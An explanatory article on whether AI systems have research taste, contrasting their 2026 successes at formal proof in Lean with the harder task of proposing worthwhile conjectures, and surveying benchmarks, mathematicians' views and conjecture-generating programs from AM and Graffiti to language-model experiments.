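# Research taste in AI systems: proposing worthwhile claims and proving given ones

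## What research taste means and what AI can already prove

Research taste is judgment about which problems, claims or experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. People began asking whether AI systems have it once those systems became good at the rest of research. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, but a person had already stated each problem. There is less evidence on whether AI systems can also find problems worth solving or state new claims worth proving, and that evidence is more mixed.

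### Claims, proofs and the programs that check them

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians think is probably true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement. Once proved, a conjecture becomes a theorem. A single counterexample, a case in which the statement fails, disproves it.

Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for about 350 years, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a broader version, under which it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved it with a computer search, which found that four are enough, as anyone can check with a calculator: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

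Most proofs are prose and formulas written for other mathematicians. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is mathematicians' favourite, partly because it has Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof in Lean. A kernel can have bugs, so Lean's developers advise people to also export a proof and run it through several independent checkers, according to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*. The checks are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

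Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof, and a statement can compile without meaning what its author intended. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena project, shows a few lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile without an error. But Lean counts zero as a natural number and the code doesn't exclude it, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of this false statement, but nothing in the software would warn the author that the code differs from Fermat's claim, so someone has to read it to check.

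The AI systems that now write formal proofs are built on language models. A language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It can search the literature, run a program or submit a proof to Lean, then use the result to choose its next step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how such systems attack a hard problem. They start from the published literature, choose a plan, split the problem into smaller statements and tackle these one by one. Several attempts can run at once, and supervising agents compare them and drop those that make no progress.

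### Taste in problems and taste in experiments

Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, describes research taste as something young scientists have to learn. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it, roughly, as the ability to choose good problems to work on. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah also includes choosing good ways to approach them, and distinguishes taste from technique, such as a chemist's skill with vials and pipettes or a machine-learning researcher's skill at programming and training models.

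*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) gives a broader definition, which it credits to Olah and to Neel Nanda, another machine-learning researcher. It defines taste as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions" when they face an open-ended choice with no obvious way to find the right answer. Taste in this sense applies throughout a project, from choosing a topic to interpreting the last graph.

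In *TasteVal*, a test that compares AI systems with human experts, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They call the rest of research "implementation", which means writing code, debugging it and running the experiments.

Strategic taste is the ability to pick a problem, and experimental taste is the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results once the problem is fixed. *TastyBench* calls experimental taste "tactical" and compares the two kinds to picking a mountain and choosing how to climb it. They overlap somewhat, because *TastyBench* also counts noticing that an anomaly deserves a closer look as strategic, and anomalies tend to turn up in the middle of an experiment. The distinction is still needed to interpret the evidence. The best model on *TasteVal* outdid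 the human experts, but *TasteVal* gives every model a fixed problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn name the choice of problems as a significant part of taste that they did not measure.

The two parts also differ in how long it takes to find a mistake. Olah observes that it often takes months to find out whether a research idea was good, so a researcher learns the answer only a few times a year, and someone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one tried. In *TasteVal*, scoring the product of an experiment usually takes less than ten minutes. Both people and AI systems therefore get far more feedback on experiments than on their choice of problems.

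Testing research judgment before anyone knows the outcome is harder than it sounds. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests look backwards, either by having a model rank finished papers or by matching its ideas to papers that later had a high impact. *TastyBench* also looks backwards, and it acknowledges that published papers mostly report experiments that succeeded, so ranking them cannot show whether a model would recognise an idea that is going to fail.

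### What makes a claim worthwhile

A claim is worth proving only if it is correct, new, nontrivial and worth knowing. A claim can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a statement giving the product of two particular 40-digit numbers can be correct, and any laptop can confirm it in far less than a second. It is also almost certainly new, because there are about 4 × 10⁷⁹ pairs of 40-digit numbers, and people and computers have worked out only a tiny fraction of the products. But the statement isn't worth knowing, and it is trivial because a program could produce billions like it by a routine procedure.

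Other claims fail for different reasons. The claim that there are infinitely many primes is correct and worth knowing, and its proof takes a real idea, but the claim isn't new because Euclid proved it. Euler's 1769 conjecture about fifth powers was new and interesting, but false. A claim can also be correct, new and very hard to establish, but uninteresting. Suppose someone multiplies two random 200-digit primes, publishes the product and throws the primes away. Recovering the primes would take an enormous amount of computing, but they would be of no interest, even if the method used to find them might deserve a paper.

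Some researchers score a conjecture's difficulty separately from its truth. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), which presents a conjecture-making program called HypothesiX, describes checking correctness by hand or with the algebra software Mathematica, and using a different measure for non-triviality. That measure draws on several counts, including how many non-trivial known results relate to a conjecture and how many take it as an assumption. The last count is poorly suited to new conjectures because no literature builds on them yet.

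Worth is the least settled of the four requirements. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of how people and language models see mathematical problems, lists reasons someone might find a problem interesting. The result may be surprising or connect to other areas, and the statement may be simple and elegant. Other reasons concern the solution, which may be elegant, need no sophisticated techniques, or contain ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Someone deciding what to prove does not have the solution yet, so they have to guess whether it will have these qualities.

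*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) argues that the aim of mathematics is a minimal conceptual framework from which people can rebuild the mathematics they have, rather than a list of true statements, which a machine could produce. By this standard, a result is interesting if it belongs in that framework. The product of two 40-digit numbers doesn't, because people can compute it from the rules of multiplication whenever they need it.

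The same four requirements apply to empirical research, where experiments take the place of proof. Correctness there is a matter of degree, and testing it takes laboratory time or computing.

### A checker for proofs, none for worth

In mathematics, checking a formal proof is mechanical, even when the proof is as long as the one released for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, has real part one half. The function's behaviour is closely connected to the irregular way prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. No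 human has read it all, Pagel notes, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages.

Certification took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the argument for the proof's correctness has four steps:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code, with identical results.
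- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Formal proofs also show that two of those checkers will never accept an incorrect proof, provided that set theory itself is sound. No step required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true, and only the first required understanding what it means.

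No comparable procedure exists for judging whether a claim is worthwhile. Earlier programs for mathematical discovery relied on proxies for interestingness, and according to *What makes a theorem interesting?* nobody had compared those proxies with the results that mathematicians single out. The paper leaves open whether interestingness is a single quantity and how far different judges agree on it.

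The usual fallback is to ask an expert. Olah recommends having a respected mentor rate each idea from 1 to 10, as a quick proxy for months of work. But Olah's note also includes a reply from the researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that, in retrospect, most of his mistakes came from heeding respected mentors' criticism, while most of his good work was what everybody had first dismissed as useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas went nowhere seldom tell the story. Neither view can be checked the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof.

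*Flood and Harvest* (2026) models the asymmetry mathematically. A generator produces statements whose validity can be checked but whose value is hidden. To produce valuable statements it has not seen before, it must also produce "certified trivia", true statements that come with proofs but that nobody wants. In practice, a system searching for a proof can fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that the checker accepts, but if a system proposes a thousand true conjectures, no checker will pick out the few that a mathematician would want to read.

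### AI proof ability in December 2026

Shortly after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and recent announcements, Pagel counts 13 famous problems solved in 2026, all with the help of AI, compared with about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometric claim that had been open for 80 years, and in July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Most mathematicians had expected both to be true. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Williams (2026)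 reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. AI systems have also translated long existing proofs into Lean, and Xena describes Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. People posed all of these problems, and according to Pagel, human mathematicians still frame the questions and steer the work. Nobody had to decide again whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, because it had been open for 167 years and carried a million-dollar prize.

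## Whether skill at proving brings judgment about what to prove

In 2022 the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers argued that a program good at proving theorems would also have to be good at choosing them. He was responding to the common prediction that computers would become strong provers but have no aesthetic sense, so people would always have to tell them what to prove. In the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, he wrote that proving statements and knowing which are worth proving "go so closely hand in hand" that a program without the second skill would prove very little. He added that a statement's interest depends on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so computers could learn to recognise it. If Gowers was right, the systems that settled famous problems in 2026 should already have some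 research taste.

### Choosing the steps of a proof

One argument that skill at proving brings judgment about what to prove is that a prover usually has to find lemmas, the intermediate statements that lead from the assumptions to the theorem. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The natural way to prove this is induction, which means showing that if the claim holds for one n, it holds for the next. But knowing only that the sum so far is some square doesn't show that adding the next odd number gives another. The prover can solve this by guessing a stronger claim, that the sum is exactly n². Adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, then gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The stronger claim makes the proof work and is also more interesting.

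Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, gives this kind of strengthening as one example of a search that is part of almost all mathematical research. (An LLM is a large language model.) In another example, a mathematician who wants to show that everything with property P also has property Q looks for a third property that follows from P and implies Q.

Such searches quickly become impractically large. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten plausible statements to try at each step. That makes 10²⁰ routes, and a program checking a million routes a second would need about three million years to try them all. If it could recognise the two most promising statements at each step, and the right one was always among them, it would have about a million routes to check, which would take about a second.

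In a comment on Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), the mathematician Will Sawin noted that research looks alike at every scale. Working out what a single sentence in a paper means can take the same loop of conjecture, attempted proof and reformulation as a decades-long research programme. This supports Gowers, because a program that had mastered the small loop would have had practice at something like the large one.

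### Search in place of a "nose"

Gowers returned to the subject in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He called the results "extraordinarily impressive", and one of them answered a question he had not necessarily expected anyone to settle in his lifetime. But his impression was that the models did not quite have a "nose", his term for the sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere.

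He admits that his evidence is informal. When he discussed open problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that looked much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower and more precise one. This sounded encouraging at first, but less so after it had happened five times with no obvious progress. Similarly, experts who studied the models' successful solutions were often amazed at first, then decided that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

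Gowers suggests that models succeed through wide knowledge and a huge number of attempts. He lists eight ways to look for a mathematical example with some desired property. One is to run through a stock of standard examples, which requires little more than knowledge and speed. Another is to leave the object unspecified, start proving that it has the property, and add requirements to it as the proof needs them. That method requires judging whether the growing list of requirements is likely to lead to an example. Gowers's suggestion would help explain why the most famous AI results up to that point were nearly all examples or counterexamples.

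Gowers gives two reasons why further training might not teach models to recognise which directions are fruitful. Published proofs leave out false starts, so models see few examples of a fruitful direction beside a fruitless one. And a system that can try everything has little incentive to learn what to skip. Developers might change that incentive by penalising dead ends during training. Gowers still thinks models will probably learn to do this quite soon.

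If Gowers's impression is accurate, it counts against his own 2022 argument. A program that settles ten major problems hardly fits the Fields Institute abstract's phrase "extremely limited in what it can prove", so knowledge and speed must be able to replace much of the judgment. The alternative is that the models have more judgment than they show in conversation. Gowers notes that the two are hard to tell apart, because an idea that seems to come from deep thought may come from a paper the model has absorbed. He proposes giving a designed set of problems to weaker models without access to some of the literature, to see which kinds they solve.

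In May 2025, Gowers gave a talk called *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* (2025). By September 2026, he had come to accept that LLMs could clearly prove interesting theorems, as he explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). His group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to do this by studying how people do it, but LLMs had succeeded without any such insight.

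In his August post, Gowers observed that the best theorems models had proved were mostly not at the level of their best counterexamples. That observation is already out of date, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. It's harder to say whether that proof, which nobody has read in full, meets Gowers's standard for a model that has acquired a nose. He wants a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics. That solution far surpassed the previous bounds by a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians then rushed to understand and use it.

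### Lemmas have a goal and research questions do not

Even perfect judgment about which lemmas to try would be only part of judging what to prove, because a mathematician choosing a lemma already has a theorem in mind. A lemma is good if it helps to prove that theorem, and the finished proof shows whether it did. Someone choosing a research question has no such theorem to judge it against.

A statement can be interesting even if it doesn't help prove the theorem that led to it. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He found that taking gaps repeatedly turns the n-th powers into a constant, n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This result never led to a proof of Fermat's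 Last Theorem, but it's a general fact about powers, and it later helped him understand polynomials. A program that scored statements only by their use in proving Fermat's theorem would have discarded it.

The computer scientist Peter Shor, also commenting on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, said almost the only sure sign he could think of that a question had been a good one is that a theorem from one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. That can happen long after the question was chosen, and Shor wondered whether it would keep happening if computers set the directions of research.

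In *First Proof*, a set of ten questions for testing AI systems, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide mathematical research into at least three parts: creating and selecting questions, developing theories and definitions for approaching them, and finding and proving answers. They think most of the important work lies in finding out "what the question actually is" and building a framework for answering it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which is about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

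First Proof tests only the last part, finding and proving answers. Most of its questions come from lemmas in larger works, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying these lemmas as crucial steps took significant effort. A model that proves one therefore hasn't had to make the choice on which Gowers's argument depends. Proving a whole famous theorem requires a system to choose its own lemmas, so such proofs are better evidence of judgment, although someone else still chose the goal.

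Choosing a lemma is also a different skill from using one. *TheoremBench* (2026) gave AI provers intermediate premises along with the theorem, which made the task easier only for models that could use them. Programs can also propose lemmas without being given a particular theorem to prove. *MathlibLemma* (2026) presents a system that looks for "folklore" lemmas, small steps that experts take for granted but that Lean's library lacks. It produced 4,028 nontrivial statements that compile. The system still has a goal, filling gaps in an existing library, though this is looser than proving a particular theorem.

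### Supplying the conclusion of a given question

Supplying the answer to a question someone else has posed is an intermediate task between proving a finished statement and inventing a question. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) tested this task in *Conjecturing*, starting from autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language such as Lean. A question like "What are the real roots of x² − 4x = 0?" can't become a complete theorem until someone fills in the answer, because without it there is nothing to prove. Even then, a correct proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is complete. Lean will accept a proof that 0 is a root, but the complete answer is 0 and 4.

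The researchers took 355 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates and 102 combinatorics problems, and reworded those that gave away the answer. For example, "Show that there are at least 1991 red points" became a question about the minimum number of red points. When they couldn't reword a problem this way, they asked whether the statement was true or false. Of the 457 problems, 178 had a numerical answer, 165 had an algebraic answer, and 114 were true-or-false questions.

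GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 then attempted each problem under three conditions. In the first, they received the question and its correct answer and had to write the formal statement. In the second, they received only the question and had to work out the answer and include it in the statement. In both cases, a model judge checked whether the right answer appeared in the right role. In the third, they had to produce only the answer, as a short piece of Lean code, which Lean checked against a reference answer. The table gives the share of problems on which each model succeeded in one attempt, and in at least one of ten.

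| Condition | GPT-4.1, one attempt | GPT-4.1, ten attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1, one attempt | DeepSeek-V3.1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, model writes the full statement | 78.8% | 98.0% | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| Answer hidden, model writes the full statement | 26.7% | 61.3% | 30.6% | 58.9% |
| Answer hidden, model writes only the answer | 3.3% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |

Hiding the answer cut the one-attempt scores by about 50 percentage points, which is fair evidence that these models were much better at translating a conclusion than at finding one. The drop to 3 or 4% in the last row is weaker evidence, because the grading changed along with the task. Lean had to confirm that the two answers were the same by unfolding definitions alone, so a correct answer in another form, such as √8 instead of 2√2, could fail. The models also often wrote definitions or lemmas instead of the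 answer. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the 114 true-or-false problems, even with ten attempts, although random guessing would get about half of them right. A score so far below chance suggests that the form of the answer was more of a problem than the mathematics.

Prompting also made a large difference. When Sivakumar and colleagues gave the models worked examples that moved between plain English and Lean, GPT-4.1's one-attempt score with the answer hidden rose from 26.7% to 55.8%. The same method without the examples reached only 28.9%. The researchers concluded that success depended less on hidden reasoning ability than on having seen what such conclusions look like.

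Both models date from 2025 and are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with late-2026 models. A newer collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), could be used for one. It contains 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and questions in it can be marked so that finding the answer counts separately from proving it. Other evidence suggests that current models are far better at supplying conclusions. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that models settled 30% of 492 open conjectures that people had posed about number sequences. AI systems had to go against the majority view to disprove the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Eight of the ten First Proof questions ask whether something is true or possible, so a solver has to decide on an answer before proving anything. In all these cases, though, a person had already chosen the question.

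### New premises

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the earlier question of where the assumptions come from. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict the result, as when a programmer works out what some code will output. Induction infers the rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents a cause or a new rule to explain it. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the creative leap in abduction.

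Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to point to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had few errors to learn from. Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall, who feels no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But a theorem prover works towards a specific conjecture, and Einstein did not have one to start from.

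The contrast is a strong reason to doubt that skill at deduction brings the ability to choose premises. The stronger claim, that language models cannot make the leap at all, depends on the idea that the leap requires simulated physical experience, and one episode in physics can't show that there is no other route. Zahavy says that the proposal is tailored to the physical sciences, and that in mathematics the leap may start from something else or aim at generality or economy. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up that point. It argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference alone explains where new mathematical content comes from, and proposes four ways it might arise.

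*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) splits the leap into four steps and tests 14 models on the first two. The researchers took 259 problems with standard answers and added constraints that made those answers wrong. In the main version of the test, three commercial models gave the correct new answer in 159 of 162 attempts. So models can abandon a default when someone tells them what has changed, but the researchers supplied both the constraints and the range of possible answers, which Einstein had to find himself.

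*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated in the laboratory sciences, because scientists have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. These results make it hard to argue that models can't propose explanations, though proposing an explanation within an established science is less demanding than proposing a new set of basic principles.

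### Proof as a proxy and the power to set goals

The link that Gowers described has held fairly well for people, but 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, have offered a reason it may not hold for machines. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems but call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. Years of training taught people both to produce answers and to formulate new questions. AI systems build on that earlier work and increasingly produce the answers directly.

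The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't claim that machines must lack taste. But its argument weakens the inference from skill at proving to judgment about what to prove. Mathematicians would reasonably trust the judgment of a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis because of how people learn to prove things, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine that learned another way.

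*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. In one response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that the standard of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual mathematician can fully absorb. Gowers declined to sign for a different reason. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, rather than the other way round, and he did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

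Others asked what follows if proofs are a poor proxy. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians have received for proving open problems. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, doubts that a list of solved problems could exhaust a subject. The 700 or so papers that OpenAI released in October barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Even if they had solved all of those problems, Calegari writes, number theory would be no more finished than chemistry was after the periodic table.

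In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians used to judge results largely by their difficulty. A lemma counted if it helped reach an established goal, but someone still had to set the goals, and good ones were seldom found ready-made, as Fermat's Last Theorem was. Now that machines can overcome technical barriers on demand, Braverman wants mathematicians to take open responsibility for deciding which questions matter. He writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though mathematicians may use AI to explore and evaluate questions.

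Braverman's essay appeared on Scott Aaronson's blog. Aaronson had joked in 2022 that once machines could solve any problem people gave them, mathematicians would retreat to saying that machines lacked John von Neumann's taste. Braverman denies that this is a retreat. His claim is about authority, so a machine with excellent taste would not refute it, and it gives no reason to predict that machines will propose bad questions.

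Braverman and Gowers disagree about what makes mathematics interesting. Gowers thinks it depends on objective features of the mathematical literature, which a program could learn. Braverman treats importance as a value that people assign and may revise. Researchers have begun to measure how far mathematicians agree about what is interesting, which bears on the dispute. A program might well learn to predict what mathematicians have valued so far, but values can shift suddenly. Braverman compares proofs becoming easy to produce to the invention of alchemy, after which nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day. An appraiser who had learned only from old price lists would badly overvalue it. Today's models might make a similar mistake, because they learned mostly from mathematics that people wrote when proofs were hard to produce.

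## How programs generate conjectures and discard the bad ones

Programs were proposing mathematical claims in the 1970s, decades before language models could prove anything difficult. Most such programs produce many candidate statements and then apply filters, which are tests that discard some of them. A filter may search for counterexamples, attempt a proof or compare a statement with earlier ones. Candidates are very easy to produce, so any taste such a program shows comes mostly from its filters.

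### Programs before language models

AM, which Douglas Lenat described in a 1976 Stanford thesis, began with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and combined them into new ones. Hand-written rules of thumb scored how interesting each concept was, and the scores helped decide what AM explored next. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But AM could not prove anything, and mathematicians already knew nearly everything notable that it found.

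Simon Colton's HR formed concepts and conjectures from examples in number theory and algebra, used a program called MACE to look for counterexamples, and used another called OTTER to try to prove the conjectures, according to *Generative Logic* (2025). One concept it formed was the refactorable number, a number divisible by its number of divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. All its divisors are odd, including the number that counts them, and only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already studied refactorable numbers in 1990 under another name.

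The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues published in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. It calculates a large number of continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions) to a few digits, looks for matches with simple expressions in the constant, and recalculates the matches to many more digits. One of its formulas is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

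Cutting off the right-hand side after one, two and three fractions gives 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845. The left-hand side is about 3.7844. Agreement to a hundred digits makes a coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't prove the formula or explain why it holds.

### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in 1984. *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) describes it as the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines, and looked for inequalities between quantities that mathematicians measure on them. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) lists the forms it tried, such as I ≤ J and I + J ≤ K + L. With 50 quantities, the second form alone gives over a million inequalities, so Graffiti needed a way to discard nearly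 all of them.

Fajtlowicz's solution was the Dalmatian rule, which *The Optimist* (2024) describes as two tests. An inequality must hold for every stored graph, and it must give a stronger bound than every earlier conjecture on at least one of those graphs.

A small example illustrates the rule. The independence number of a graph is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line. Suppose the program has stored a triangle, a path of four points, a star with three leaves around a centre, and a ring of five points (the 5-cycle). Their independence numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 2. Suppose it has also kept one lower bound on the independence number, n/(1 + Δ), where n is the number of points and Δ, the maximum degree, is the largest number of lines meeting at a point. This bound holds for every graph. If we repeatedly pick a point and delete it along with its neighbours until nothing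 is left, each pick removes at most 1 + Δ points, so we make at least n/(1 + Δ) picks, and no two picked points are joined.

The table shows four more candidates for a lower bound. The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others.

| Quantity | Triangle | 4-point path | 3-leaf star | 5-cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | |
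| n/(1 + Δ) | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 | Already kept |
| Radius | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Kept |
| n/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Fails on the triangle and the 5-cycle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dropped as uninformative |
| n/2, rounded down | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Kept, although false |

The program keeps the radius as a lower bound because it never exceeds the independence number on these graphs, and it is larger than the existing bound, n/(1 + Δ), on the path and the 5-cycle. The program discards "at least n/2" because that would require at least 1.5 for the triangle, whose independence number is 1. It also discards "at least 1", which is true but never larger than n/(1 + Δ).

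The last row shows a weakness of the first test. Rounding n/2 down gives a bound that holds on all four graphs and beats both kept bounds on the star, but it is false in general. If four points are all joined to one another, the independence number is 1, and the bound gives 2. The program can't detect the error until someone adds that graph. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) explains that users of TxGraffiti, a later program in the same tradition, can enter counterexamples, and each one changes the list of conjectures.

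One of Graffiti's own conjectures shows a limit of the second test. To find a graph's residue, list the number of lines at each point in decreasing order. Delete the first number, d, subtract 1 from each of the next d numbers, put the list back in order, and repeat until only zeros are left. The residue is the number of zeros. For the path, the list goes from 2, 2, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0 and then to 0, 0, so the residue is 2. Graffiti conjectured that the independence number is always at least the residue, and Odile Favaron, Maryvonne Mahéo and Jean-François Saclé later proved it. On the four stored graphs the residue is 1, 2, 3 and 2, which equals the independence number each time. Once the program has kept this bound, no correct lower bound can give a higher value on any stored graph, so the test will reject every other lower bound on the independence number, however deep. The program can accept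 a new one only after someone adds a graph whose residue is less than its independence number. One such graph has five points, and its only lines join two of the points to each of the other three. Its independence number is 3 and its residue is 2.

The Dalmatian rule tests whether a bound adds information about the stored graphs, which is only part of what makes it worth proving. A cruder filter can also keep good conjectures. Early versions of TxGraffiti ranked inequalities only by the number of stored graphs for which the two sides were equal. *In Reverie Together* (2025) reports that one inequality from that period, which combines the residue with two other quantities, is still among the most intriguing and difficult problems the program has produced.

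### Guessing and refuting with language models

With language models, researchers no longer need to fix the form of a conjecture in advance. In an early experiment, Chuharski, Rojas Collins and Meringolo (*Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, 2024) asked three models for conjectures in group theory, the study of symmetries and how they combine. They chose a recent and little-studied construction, the solubilizer, so that the models would have few known results to repeat. The solubilizer of an element x contains every element y such that x and y together generate a soluble group. A soluble group is one that can be built up in stages from groups in which the order of combination doesn't matter.

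Each model received the definition, results from seven papers and a list of conjectures that had already failed. It then proposed a conjecture and wrote code in GAP, a program for computing with groups, to look for a counterexample. If the code crashed, the model had two chances to repair it. When the code found a counterexample, the researchers added the failed conjecture to the list and repeated the process.

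| Stage | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 249 | 258 | 250 | 757 |
| Unique conjectures | 94 | 89 | 237 | 420 |
| Code did not run | 33 | 44 | 194 | 271 |
| Counterexample found | 36 | 41 | 32 | 109 |
| No counterexample found | 25 | 4 | 11 | 40 |

Only 420 of the outputs (55.48%) were unique. (*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* gives the same percentage but a total of 792, which is inconsistent with that count and percentage.) The largest loss after that came from code failures, which left 271 of the unique conjectures untested. Forty conjectures survived, about 5% of everything the models produced.

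This filter favoured claims that were easy to check, and the survivors were not the best of the batch. GPT-4o had the most survivors, but many of its conjectures were about the size of the solubilizer, which is easy to test, and Chuharski and colleagues found its survivors more obvious than those of the other two models. Claude had failed to write working code for some of the conjectures the researchers considered potentially interesting.

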